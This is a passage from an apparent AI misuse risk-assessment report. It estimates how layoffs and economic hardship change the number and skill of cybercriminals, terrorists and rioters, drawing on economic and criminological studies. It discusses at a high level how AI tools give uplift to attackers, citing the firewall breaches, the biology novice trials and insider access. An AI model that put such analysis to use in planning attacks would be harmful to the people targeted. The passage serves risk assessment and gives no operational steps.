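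A larger part probably comes from people who were never laid off. When a big employer closes, shops lose customers, other firms cut pay and school-leavers find fewer jobs. The mass-layoff studies mostly remove these effects by design. Bennett and Ouazad, for instance, compared workers in the same municipality and year, so their estimate leaves out anything that raised crime among all of them.

In a working paper, *Mass Layoffs and the Dynamics of Local Crime Rates*, Rollins (2024) found signs of this wider effect in the US. In counties where manufacturers laid off at least 1% of the labour force in a year, employment fell by 2.3% on average and property crime rose by 6.1%. Crime kept growing for up to five years, whereas displaced workers' offending levelled off or declined in the individual-level studies. The most likely explanation is that hardship spread to other people. Weaker policing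 was probably not the cause, because police numbers and the share of crimes that police solved did not fall.

Crime can depend on pay as well as employment, so Edlich and Slok's wage findings are relevant here. Rollins reports that Gould and colleagues (2002) found that the wages of low-skilled men explained long-run US crime trends better than unemployment did. In Brazil, where tariff cuts in the 1990s hurt some regions more than others, Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea (2018) found instead that employment influenced homicide rates more than earnings, public services or inequality did. Homicide is a poor stand-in for online fraud, so their study is more useful as evidence that a regional slump can raise crime than as a source for the multiplier.

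Unemployment insurance seems to work at this level too. Rollins reports that Beach and Lopresti (2019) found that competition from Chinese imports raised crime in US local labour markets, except in states with the most generous unemployment insurance. This evidence from a rich country supports the Brazilian result.

Area-level estimates have two drawbacks for a misuse assessment. Even in careful studies, other local changes that accompany unemployment may explain some of the increase in crime. The estimates also measure the number of crimes rather than the number of offenders, so a 6% increase could come from 6% more offenders or from the same offenders committing 6% more crimes. An assessor who raises the number of actors by 6%, and then also raises attempts per actor because unemployed people have more time, counts some of the same crimes twice. The individual-level studies come closer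 to counting people, but imperfectly, since someone who commits more crimes is also more likely to be prosecuted at least once.

### Whether the results carry over to online crime

The studies mostly measure men who commit ordinary offences and get caught. Men account for 81% of prosecutions in the Brazilian data. In Medellín, women lost about as much income as men, but the rise in arrests was mostly among men. Many of the US office-support workers whose jobs McKinsey expects to disappear are women, so layoffs in office support might produce fewer new offenders than the same number in construction.

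The increase also varied by type of crime. In Brazil, robbery prosecutions rose by 91% and drug-related ones by more than 50%. The average rise for all economic crime was 43%, which means the remaining offences in that category, including fraud, must have risen by less than that on average. Language models are of little use to street robbers, so the part of the increase most relevant to AI misuse is probably smaller than the headline figure.

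Crime records could also overstate the effect if police watch unemployed people more closely. Britto and colleagues checked this by looking only at people caught in the act, where police have less discretion, and found a larger increase of 134%. Researchers can't repeat this check for online fraud, because police rarely see the offence happen and often never identify the offender.

The most direct evidence on hacking gives little support for applying the layoff figures to it. Weulen Kranenbarg (2018) followed Dutch adults whom the police had suspected of an offence between 2000 and 2012, and compared periods when the same person did and did not have a job. Employment reduced traditional offending but had no statistically significant relationship with cyber-offending. If anything, the estimates pointed toward more cyber-offending during employment. A job can give a person skills, equipment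 and access to systems worth attacking, and a layoff takes some of that away. But the study had only 870 cybercrime suspects, compared with more than a million for traditional crime, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its data also end a decade before chatbots could write working code.

Online fraud needs less technical access than hacking, and the evidence is more mixed. Research on West African "yahoo boys", online fraudsters who are often university students, identifies unemployment as an important reason they start. A student thesis by Liu (2020) found that complaints of online crime rose with unemployment within US states, but the amount of money lost did not. Complaints come from victims, and the offender may live in another country, so the link could mean that unemployed people are easier to deceive, for example with fake job offers.

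Park, Cho and colleagues counted perpetrators instead in *The economics of cybercrime*, using US state data for 2004–10. They found no clear overall relationship between internet access and the number of online offenders. The relationship was stronger in states with higher incomes, more education and less poverty, though also in more unequal ones. If poverty were the main cause of online crime, one would expect nearly the reverse. At least in those years, people needed equipment and know-how to commit online crime. AI may since have reduced that requirement, which would make these findings too reassuring today.

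The pandemic is a poor test of how job loss affects crime because too much else changed at once. Complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre rose by about 70% between 2019 and 2020, to nearly 800,000, as US unemployment soared. But people also moved their work and shopping online, which gave existing fraudsters more targets, and the emergency benefits attracted fraud, much of it using stolen identities. Those benefits also paid many low-paid workers more than their old jobs had. If the Brazilian results apply, this should have prevented much of the crime that job loss would otherwise have caused. An assessor therefore cannot treat the 70% rise as the effect of unemployment, or even be sure how much of it came from new offenders.

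### A range for the number of actors

Each body of evidence implies a different multiplier, depending on how many people lose their jobs and how strongly they respond.

| Assumption | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Online crime does not respond to job loss, or benefits cancel the effect | 10% × 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% of workers lose their jobs and respond as in Brazil | 10% × 43% | 1.04 |
| 20% lose their jobs and respond as in Brazil | 20% × 43% | 1.09 |
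| 20% lose their jobs and respond like Medellín workers without credit | 20% × 63% | 1.13 |
| Unemployment rises 5 points and the high area-level estimate applies | 5 × 6% | 1.30 |

For a severe shock, a defensible range for the multiplier on the number of actors is 1.0 to 1.3, with a best guess of about 1.05 if a tenth of the relevant workers lose their jobs and 1.1 if a fifth do. The best guess is close to the individual-level estimates because they come closer to counting people and have a clearer causal basis. The upper end allows for hardship that spreads beyond the people laid off. It is an area-level figure that already includes some extra attempts, so attempts per actor should stay unchanged when using 1.3 unless separate evidence supports raising them.

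Scenario A belongs near the bottom of the range while benefits last, and scenario C belongs nearer the top than scenario B does. The range doesn't fit scenario D, because a baseline built on local data from a fragile state already includes the effect of low incomes there.

Cheap AI tools might make job loss increase offending by more than any of these studies found. If displaced workers' offending tripled, the multiplier would be 1.2 with a tenth of workers displaced and 1.4 with a fifth. Tripling is a reasonable stress test, but no study supports an increase that large.

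None of this evidence supports doubling the number of actors. If every worker lost their job and responded as workers did in Brazil, the multiplier would be only 1.43. If each percentage point of unemployment adds 6% to property crime, unemployment would have to rise by about 17 points to double it, assuming the relationship holds far outside the conditions in which anyone has measured it.

In SaferAI's ransomware example, a multiplier of 1.05 to 1.3 would raise the number of gangs from 10 to between 10.5 and 13. The original estimate ranged from 1 to 40 gangs, so the uncertainty about how many already exist is much larger than the likely effect of a recession. Even this small increase assumes that new offenders form gangs in proportion to their numbers. The multiplier fits amateur fraud better than organised extortion, because one person can send phishing emails but a ransomware gang needs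 about ten people who can work together.

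## Estimating how skilled the new recruits will be

An attack in SaferAI's ransomware example has nine steps and fails if any step fails, so small differences in skill compound. A typical gang completes the whole attack 6.4% of the time. If a beginner is 20% less likely than that gang to complete each step, and an expert is 10% more likely, the beginner completes the attack about 0.9% of the time and the expert about 15%. With the same number of attempts each, one expert would complete as many attacks as about 17 beginners.

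Job loss might therefore raise successful attacks by much more or much less than the estimated 5–10% increase in actors, depending on how skilled the recruits are. Adding ten attackers to every hundred raises successful attacks by about 1% if all ten are beginners and by about 23% if all ten are experts. Experts can also help other attackers. The gangs in the example rent their ransomware, so a talented programmer who joined the service that supplies it could improve the odds of every gang that rents it.

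### How a downturn can improve the pool of volunteers

The main theory of recruit quality comes from research on terrorism. In *The Quality of Terror*, Bueno De Mesquita (2005) modelled a government, a terrorist organisation and the people who might volunteer for it. People with low ability or little education have the least lawful income to give up, so they are the most likely to volunteer. But the organisation screens the volunteers and picks the most capable.

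Suppose a group has ten places. In a good year, 50 people apply and three of them have the skills the group wants, so it fills the other seven places with people who lack those skills. In a recession, skilled people lose their jobs too, so 100 people apply and 12 of them are skilled. The group can then fill all ten places with skilled people, which makes it more capable even though it is no larger.

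Terrorists are often better educated than their neighbours, yet terrorism tends to rise in recessions. In the model, both can be true because the group turns away most of its poor applicants. A researcher who looked only at the members might therefore conclude that hardship was irrelevant.

Records from the Islamic State support the screening part of the model. *Who Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber?* (Morris 2020) compared recruits who volunteered for suicide attacks with those who chose ordinary fighting, and found that more educated recruits were less likely to volunteer. If suicide attackers are still often well educated, it is probably because leaders choose educated recruits.

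Screening only works if a group has more applicants than places and can tell skilled applicants from unskilled ones. A ransomware gang with steady income might meet both conditions, although it has to judge strangers online, some of whom may be police. Nobody screens a person who starts sending phishing emails alone. A downturn could therefore raise the average skill of organised gangs without changing their number much, while adding many unskilled people to amateur fraud.

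### Unemployment and the quality of Palestinian attackers

*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) tested the model on 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between September 2000 and December 2006. It compared each attacker's education, age and militant record with unemployment in their home district in the quarter before the attack.

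When unemployment was one percentage point higher, the next attacker was 1.4 points more likely to have some higher education, 0.8 points more likely to have a militant record and 0.6 points more likely to be over 20. Only about 20% of the attackers had any higher education, so a five-point rise in unemployment, about the size of a typical swing, was associated with a share roughly a third higher. It was also associated with an 18% higher chance that the target was a large city.

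Benmelech and colleagues found that the number of attacks did not rise with unemployment once they allowed for trends common to all districts. The screening model predicts this if the organisation's choices, rather than the supply of volunteers, determine how many attacks it launches. A field study they cite reported that Hamas, the largest of the groups, had trouble choosing among its many volunteers.

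The evidence is weaker on whether attacks succeed, which matters most for the success term. Unemployment had no consistent relationship with the number of casualties or with whether the attack failed. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that chance affects outcomes more than it affects the choice of attacker. They also point to earlier work in which better-qualified attackers killed more people and failed less often when sent to important targets. Unemployment could plausibly affect outcomes indirectly, through attackers' qualifications, but they did not detect such an effect in the outcomes.

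These are also correlations from a small sample. There were too few attackers to compare each district only with itself over time, so lasting differences between districts could explain part of the result. Nablus and Jenin, for instance, were home to 45% of the attackers, and Nablus has a large university. The estimates are also unstable, because in the shorter period for which curfew records exist, the effect on education falls by more than half and the effect on age disappears. The unemployment measure includes people who were not looking for work and averages 59%, so a five-point change in it is hard to compare with a five-point change in unemployment elsewhere.

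Evidence from a larger dataset is mixed. *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment* (Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues, 2021) uses leaked Islamic State records on 3,965 foreign recruits, 31% of whom had a university-level education. It matches the number of recruits from each country and education level with unemployment in the same group, which tests fairly directly whether unemployed graduates become recruits.

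Brockmeyer and colleagues found no relationship on average between unemployment and the number of recruits. In countries near Syria and Iraq, however, one extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 15% more recruits, while in countries more than 2,500 miles away it was associated with about 20% fewer. They think travel costs explain the difference, since recruits often paid their own way and unemployed people could not afford a long journey. Online crime requires no travel, so the nearby countries are probably the better comparison. But a lack of cash can keep people out of any activity that is expensive to start, and cheap AI tools may lower that expense.

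### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left an unusually large number of specialists with dangerous skills short of money. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, describes tiny, often late salaries, hunger strikes, and nuclear physicists looking for work as tram operators. In 1996 the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself. The biological weapons programme had used about fifty research and production centres, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, thousands of its scientists became unemployed or underemployed.

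Ball and Gerber reported a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* About 21% said they would consider moving to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Scientists with weapons experience were no more or less willing than the others. Twelve percent of those who had received Western grants were willing, compared with 25% of those who had not.

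The grants may not account for that whole gap, because scientists who win foreign grants tend to have better prospects and more Western contacts anyway. The evidence that money kept people in their field is stronger. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) examines a programme funded by the financier George Soros that paid more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. She compared people just above and just below the eligibility cut-off and found that the grants made recipients more likely to stay in science. She did not measure whether anyone sold weapons knowledge.

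Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Most seem to have responded to hunger and late pay by taking worse but lawful jobs.

Survey answers were therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Respondents could say yes to a hypothetical job in Iran without consequence, but taking one meant leaving home, getting past the security services and, for many, overcoming a sense of duty that Ball and Gerber also found in their answers. The survey also missed people at the atomic energy ministry's institutes, because the ministry refused access, and anyone who had already emigrated, so its results could be off in either direction.

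Secret sales of weapons knowledge are hard to count, and even one can matter. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Press reports identified him as a former Soviet scientist, though he denied helping with weapons. The Soviet case suggests that very few experts defected despite severe hardship, but that each defector could do so much harm that even a low rate is not fully reassuring.

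### Skilled recruits who were not poor

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had attracted scientists without the help of a recession. Many of its members joined in the late 1980s, during one of the strongest job markets in Japan's history. Its senior figures included a chemist with a graduate degree, a former graduate student in virology and a heart surgeon. They gave up good prospects because they believed in the movement and its leader.

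Aum also shows that general scientific ability is not enough. It had money, laboratories and trained people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, attributed much of the difference in results between the chemical and biological programmes to practical know-how, which the group had in chemistry but lacked in biology. A laid-off scientist without experience in the relevant field might therefore add little.

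*Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, describes a case between Aum and the screening model. It found that, among Islamist militants from the Muslim world whose university subject was known, about 45% had studied engineering, far above engineers' share of graduates. The book rejects the idea that groups were simply recruiting bomb-makers, and part of its explanation is economic. From the 1970s, universities in the Middle East and North Africa produced many more engineers than could find jobs at the level they expected. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could still find good jobs, they were not over-represented among militants.

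But engineers were also over-represented among jihadists in Western countries, where their job prospects were better, so Gambetta and Hertog argue that a preference for order and clear answers also attracts some engineers to radical movements. The economic part of their argument is about disappointed ambition more than poverty. It fits the shortage of graduate jobs in the US better than the layoff studies do, because those graduates also trained for careers that did not appear. Very few people turn to violence in any country, though, and the US graduates have many alternatives that a Cairo engineer in 1980 lacked.

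There is little reason to expect unemployment to change the supply of experts much for attacks meant to kill on a large scale. Money matters more in crimes that people commit for profit.

### What AI did for cybercriminals up to the end of 2025

The best evidence on how AI interacts with criminals' skills comes from their own conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from underground cybercrime forums, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely.

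AI mostly helped people who could already program. They used chatbots to find errors and write routine code, much as programmers in ordinary companies do, and often for legal work. Beginners got little out of it because they did not know what to ask for and could not tell which part of the result was broken. They could also already download working scripts for most of what they wanted to do. Chatbots sold for crime attracted a lot of excitement but almost no reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

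SaferAI's simulated experts had predicted roughly the reverse, that amateurs would gain most. Hughes and colleagues did find people using AI for romance scams, spam websites and other high-volume schemes, but these still took a lot of manual work to make money.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may come through the labour market, if layoffs push skilled developers into fraud and hacking. Forum threads about AI and employment increased sharply in 2025, and some users complained that they could no longer find freelance web work. These threads are evidence of anxiety among people already on the forums, but the researchers did not measure whether any developers had arrived because of a layoff.

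The suggestion also fits poorly with another of their findings, that programming skill matters only marginally in most cybercrime. The harder part is often the dull work of administration, handling customers and moving money. If so, a laid-off accounts clerk or call-centre supervisor might be more useful to a scam operation than a web developer. McKinsey expects many of the lost jobs to be in that kind of office support, though it is unclear whether these workers would be willing to join a scam.

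Anyone can join the forums, so their posts provide little evidence about closed groups. A criminal who has found a profitable method also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods have usually led to guides and tools for sale on the forums, and they found few of either.

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, reached a more alarming conclusion by checking whether the trend in reported abuse broke at ChatGPT's release. Weekly reports of malicious internet addresses jumped by about 1.1 million, roughly a quarter of the level just before. Weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by about 720, or around three-quarters.

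Only the timing connects these jumps to AI. Luu and Samuel had no comparison series, such as a type of abuse that AI could not have affected, so anything else that changed in late 2022 could be responsible. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, which may have encouraged both scams and reporting. The jumps also came suspiciously fast, because criminals would have needed time to learn what a new and fairly limited chatbot could do. Luu and Samuel urge caution about causation. Even if AI did cause the increase, counting reports cannot show whether beginners or experts were behind it.

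### Evidence from 2026

Both studies describe older AI. The abuse data end in October 2023 and the forum data end in December 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker or small group with limited technical skills had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. A few years earlier, that would have taken a larger or more skilled team. But AI made up for the attacker's limited skills mostly against badly protected systems. When a target had better defences, the attacker tended to move on.

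Experiments in biology suggest a similar limit. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported in 2026 that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without. The research group Active Site then ran a randomised trial of physical laboratory work with 153 novices. In that trial, 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial used models from mid-2025. Still, the two studies together give some reason to think that AI replaces on-screen skill sooner than manual skill. Since nearly all of a cyberattack happens on a screen, the forum study's finding about beginners could go out of date quickly.

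Readers can't tell from one successful attacker how many others tried the same thing and failed. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and they sell protection against the threats they describe.

The same caution applies to the only direct data on job-seekers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, studied 2,225 job advertisements and résumés posted on underground forums between January 2023 and June 2025. The number of posts doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, and by 2025 résumés outnumbered vacancies by 55% to 45%. The screening model requires a surplus of applicants, and these figures suggest there is one, although one person can post several résumés. Kaspersky blamed layoffs and an influx of younger people, but did not establish why people were looking for work. The median age of 24 also suggests that the applicants include more school-leavers than senior engineers.

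### Laid-off insiders

A dismissed employee may know which systems matter, who approves payments and where the backups are. If the company is slow to close accounts, the employee may still have access. In SaferAI's example, attackers have a 60% chance of getting in and a 6.4% chance of completing the attack. An otherwise average attacker who was certain to get in would have a 10.7% chance of completing it.

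This advantage applies mainly to one target and fades as passwords and staff change. Layoffs also seem to provoke less revenge than firings. The US Secret Service and the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that 59% of the culprits were former employees or contractors. Of those, 48% had been fired and only 7% had been laid off. The cases date from 1996 to 2002 and cover only sabotage, so they would not include a desperate worker selling access to a gang.

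AI could help an insider with the parts of an attack outside their job. In December 2025, US prosecutors accused two brothers of destroying about 96 government databases just after a contractor fired them, and said one brother had asked an AI tool how to hide the evidence. Both had worked in IT and had earlier convictions for hacking, and their access contributed far more to the damage than the AI tool did.

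An assessor should treat insiders as a separate scenario with a short time limit, perhaps a few months after a large layoff. Including them in the general pool would mean assuming that every new recruit has an advantage that very few have.

### Whether AI replaces skill or amplifies it

The importance of recruits' skill depends on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between beginners and experts. If a good model lets a beginner perform like an expert, an assessor only needs to estimate the number of recruits. But if AI helps experts more than beginners, the skills of the people who lost their jobs matter a great deal.

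The figures from the start of this section illustrate the difference. Suppose that in the first case AI gives everyone the expert's 15% chance of success. In the second, it leaves beginners at 0.9%, raises existing gangs from 6.4% to 9.6% and doubles the experts' chance to 30%. In both cases, we assume layoffs add ten recruits to every hundred attackers. The table shows the average chance of success with layoffs divided by the average with the same AI and no layoffs.

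| New recruits | Without AI | AI replaces skill | AI amplifies skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beginners | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All experts | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The marginal risk from AI depends on how skilled the recruits are. If AI replaces skill and each attacker makes one attempt, it adds 8.6 successes among a hundred attackers in a stable year. Ten extra beginners raise that to 10.0, a 16% increase. Ten extra experts would leave it at 8.6, because they could already do what the AI helps others do.

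If AI amplifies skill, it adds 3.2 successes in a stable year and 4.7, or 47% more, in a year with ten extra experts. Ten extra beginners make no difference. So a developer whose model mainly helps beginners should watch for mass layoffs of any kind, while one whose model mainly helps experts should pay more attention to smaller layoffs among programmers and security staff.

Evidence up to 2025 suggests that AI amplifies attackers' existing skill rather than replacing it. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI replaces skill in routine attacks on weak targets but still mainly amplifies it in attacks on well-defended ones. An assessor can test a specific model by giving beginners and experts the same tasks, with and without AI, and checking whether AI narrows the gap between them.

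For a shock that adds about 10% to the number of actors, a reasonable range for the success multiplier is 0.9 to 1.2, with a best guess of 1.0. The multiplier should be a little below 1 for amateur fraud, since the extra crime in the early Danish study came from workers with at most a high school education. It should be a little above 1 for organised gangs that can choose among applicants, and the case for this is strongest in scenario B, where programmers are among those losing work.

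The success multiplier should not vary independently of the number of actors. The highest estimate for the actor multiplier, 1.3, assumes that hardship spreads through a whole area, which would mostly produce beginners. If all the newcomers were beginners and AI did not help them, the success multiplier would fall to about 0.8, and 30% more actors would produce only about 4% more successful attacks. If AI made up for their lack of skill, the same newcomers would produce 30% more successful attacks.

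## Judging whether hardship will produce political violence

The estimates so far concern crime for profit. Economic pressure might also lead people to riot, join an armed group or attack the companies and officials they blame. Researchers disagree about how much of this violence hardship causes, and in some wars attacks were less common where unemployment was higher. Separating the motives resolves some of the disagreement, because people who fight for pay respond to hardship differently from people who want to kill for a cause.

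Political violence belongs in a misuse assessment only when the attackers use AI, for example by using a chatbot to find a councillor's home address. Throwing a brick through a data centre window is not AI misuse. A multiplier for a political motive describes how many people want to attack, so the assessor still has to estimate how much AI would help them.

### Three predictions about hardship and rebellion

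Opportunity cost applies to rebellion much as it does to crime. Suppose a farm labourer earns $100 a month, an armed group offers $120, and the labourer would want an extra $40 a month to accept the danger. The labourer stays on the farm, but would do better by joining if crop prices collapsed and the farm wage dropped to $60.

The labourer might also join if the farm wage stayed at $100 but the group could now pay $180, perhaps because it had begun extorting money from a nearby oil company. Economists call this the rapacity effect, in which violence rises because there is more wealth to seize, and it implies that a boom can be as dangerous as a slump.

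A third view puts less weight on what recruits want. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, argue that rebellion breaks out where the government is too weak to stop it. Poorly run local police cannot find rebels, and soldiers who retaliate against whole villages drive more people to join them. On this view, poor countries have more civil wars mainly because low income goes with weak policing. Fearon and Laitin also found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have civil wars than others with the same income per person.

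*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) mapped the wealth of ethnic groups around the world and found that, in very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the national average. The study disputes the idea that grievances matter little. Inequality between individuals may matter less than inequality between groups whose members already share an identity.

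These views imply different risks in scenario B, in which office workers lose their jobs but the police stay at full strength. If people rebel because they have little income to lose, B is somewhat more dangerous than a normal year. If they rebel because policing is weak, B is about as safe as a normal year, and the danger begins in C, when the government cuts services. Comparing rich and poor countries cannot show which view is right, because poor countries tend to have both weak police and many people with little income to lose.

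### Coffee and oil in Colombia

World commodity prices offer a better test, since they can change local incomes quickly for reasons unrelated to local politics. Between 1998 and 2003, growing production in Brazil and Vietnam pushed the price of coffee down by 73%, as Dube and Vargas describe in *Resource Curse in Reverse*. Colombia, a large coffee producer, was then in a civil war involving left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries.

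Dube and Vargas (2007), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with those that grew little. When coffee prices fell, violence rose more in the coffee areas, where wages had dropped and armed groups could recruit more cheaply. Conflict in the oil region instead increased when oil prices rose and local government budgets grew, leaving more money to steal.

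Dube and Vargas explain the difference between the coffee and oil results by labour. Coffee employs many people, so its price affects wages. Oil employs few, so a higher price enlarges the prize without giving potential recruits better work. Neither the prize nor state capacity explains both results alone. If only the prize mattered, cheaper coffee should have calmed the coffee areas because there was less to take, and if only state capacity mattered, bigger budgets should have calmed the oil region.

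The war was already under way, though, and its armed groups had leaders, weapons and recruiters. The Colombian evidence is about how a price shock intensifies a war, and is little help in judging whether a war would start in a country at peace.

### What 46 natural experiments found

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, checked whether the Colombian pattern holds elsewhere. They searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that compared places over time as world prices changed. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale, which gave 88 estimates.

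Averaged over all commodities, price changes had no detectable effect on conflict, but this average combines effects in opposite directions. The table gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in price.

| Commodity | Average for the studies examined | Average allowing the true effect to vary by place |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 | −0.009 (could be chance) |
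| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as river diamonds | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Commercially mined minerals | 0.000 | +0.003 (could be chance) |
| All types | −0.001 (could be chance) | +0.004 (could be chance) |

These small numbers can imply large effects because commodity prices can change enormously. Coffee prices rose by 190% between 1993 and 1998, and Blair and colleagues calculate that their farm estimate would imply 55% fewer attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia.

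The difference between the two columns matters for anyone applying the results somewhere new. The first column summarizes the studies already done, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The second assumes those studies are a sample from many possible places, each with its own true effect. The oil result is the same in both columns, but the farm result shrinks by more than half in the second and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.165).

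The estimated effect also varies widely between places. If the true effects follow the bell curve that the second method assumes, higher farm prices would increase conflict in about two places out of five. Blair and colleagues point out that some of the exceptions involve crops that need relatively little labour, such as bananas grown on large plantations. That fits the theory, but they found this explanation after seeing the results.

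An assessor should therefore be more confident in the general idea that effects depend on who earns the money than in any number for a particular country.

### Whether price shocks start civil wars

One study in the meta-analysis, by Bazzi and Blattman (2014), found that farm prices had little effect on the start of full civil wars. They concluded that even large shocks in high-risk countries did not start new conflicts. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and traced the result to how they had measured prices.

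A country's price index combines the prices of its exports, weighted by how much of each it sells. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as exports changed. But if farmers abandon their coffee because they expect fighting, coffee's weight falls, and the index reflects the expected fighting as well as world prices. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduced the chance that a civil war would start by about 30% of its usual level.

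If the usual risk of conflict is 2% a year, that rise in prices would lower it to 1.4%. The model is linear, so an equally large fall in prices would raise it to 2.6%. Most countries would remain at peace either way.

Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is convincing, since the index is meant to isolate the effect of prices. But the result is still fragile, because it disappears with another reasonable-looking index. It also comes only from poorer countries that depend on commodities, and layoffs in a rich country with working courts and elections are a very different shock.

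### Where more unemployment came with fewer attacks

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen, Felter and Shapiro, 2011) is the best-known evidence against the simple view that higher unemployment leads to more political violence. It compared unemployment with insurgent attacks within Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines. Places with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. Unemployment had no clear relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

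There are two possible explanations for finding less insurgent violence where unemployment is higher. Poor residents may sell information about insurgents for less, so the army learns more for the same money. Or checkpoints and road closures may both prevent attacks and destroy jobs, in which case unemployment itself has no effect on violence.

Insurgent groups may also have all the volunteers they need, as Hamas apparently did. AI could make this more common by automating a small group's propaganda, translation and research. The group would then need fewer recruits, and unemployment would be a weaker predictor of how much harm it can do.

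Research on terrorists' backgrounds supports the same conclusion. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Maleckova, 2003) examined the records of 129 fighters from the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah who had died in action. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33% of the Lebanese population, and 47% had at least some secondary education, compared with 38% of the population.

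These figures don't prove that poverty has no effect on who volunteers, since armed groups may choose their better-educated applicants. But they make it hard to argue that most terrorists are people with nothing to lose. Krueger and Maleckova also looked at Palestinian opinion polls, which involve no such selection, and found that support for attacks on Israelis was no lower among educated people than among others.

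### A job programme for former fighters in Liberia

All of this evidence comes from data on districts or countries, or from records of people who had already joined. Blattman and Annan (2014) instead ran an experiment with individuals, reported in *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?* Liberia's civil war had ended in 2003, but thousands of former fighters were still mining, logging or tapping rubber illegally in areas the state barely controlled.

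The charity Action on Armed Violence offered farm training to some of 1,123 high-risk men, chosen at random. The training lasted three or four months and included counselling and classes on managing anger. Graduates also got about $125 worth of tools and supplies and help moving to a farming community. Nearly three-quarters of the men offered a place attended.

Fourteen months later, the men who had attended earned about $12 a month more and spent about 20% less time on illegal mining and similar work, though few had given up illegal work completely.

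When a war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, recruiters offered experienced Liberian fighters $500 to $1,500 to join. None of the men in the study went, as far as Blattman and Annan know, and the war soon ended. But those who had attended the programme reported 24% fewer contacts and plans connected with recruitment. About 4% of them were willing to fight for $1,000, compared with 8% of the control group.

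The most useful result came from a supply problem. About a third of the men had chosen to raise pigs or poultry and never got their full package. The charity promised them animals or cash later, so a man who went to Côte d'Ivoire risked being away when the payment arrived. Compared with the control group, recruitment activity was 31% lower among these men and 17% lower among men who had chosen vegetables.

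Money the men expected therefore seems to have deterred them more than tools they already had did. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because the men chose for themselves whether to raise animals or grow vegetables, and the gap on this measure could be due to chance. The gap was somewhat clearer on a broader index of recruitment risk. All the answers were also self-reported, but Blattman and Annan argue that the men weren't simply trying to please the interviewers, since they reported no improvement in the fighting and aggression that the classes had targeted.

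The programme Blattman and Annan studied changed what the men did for money, but had no clear effect on their aggression, approval of violence or views on democracy. They chose a setting where ideology played little part, so their results apply best to paid participation in violence.

The promised payment deterred fighting partly because going to fight meant leaving the village and missing it. A person can spread disinformation or attack a government website for pay without leaving home or missing a payment. Income support may still reduce the need for such work, as benefits reduced crime in Brazil, but the extra deterrent that Blattman and Annan found would mostly disappear when the work is online.

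### Budget cuts and riots

Riots and violent protests are far more likely than civil war in a rich country, and public spending seems to affect how often they happen. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and Anarchy* (2011), counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to the late 2000s. Years with spending cuts of at least 1% of GDP had about a third more of these events than years when spending grew, and years with cuts of 5% or more had about twice as many.

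Governments often cut spending during recessions, and recessions could cause unrest on their own, but the link between cuts and unrest remained after Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth. Tax rises had little effect on unrest. People may react more strongly to losing a service than to paying for one, or the cuts may fall on people who are more willing to protest.

For scenario C, this suggests a multiplier of about 1.3 for moderate cuts and up to 2 for very deep ones. The multiplier applies to total unrest, in which a peaceful demonstration counts as much as an assassination, so a multiplier of 2 does not justify doubling the estimated number of violent attackers.

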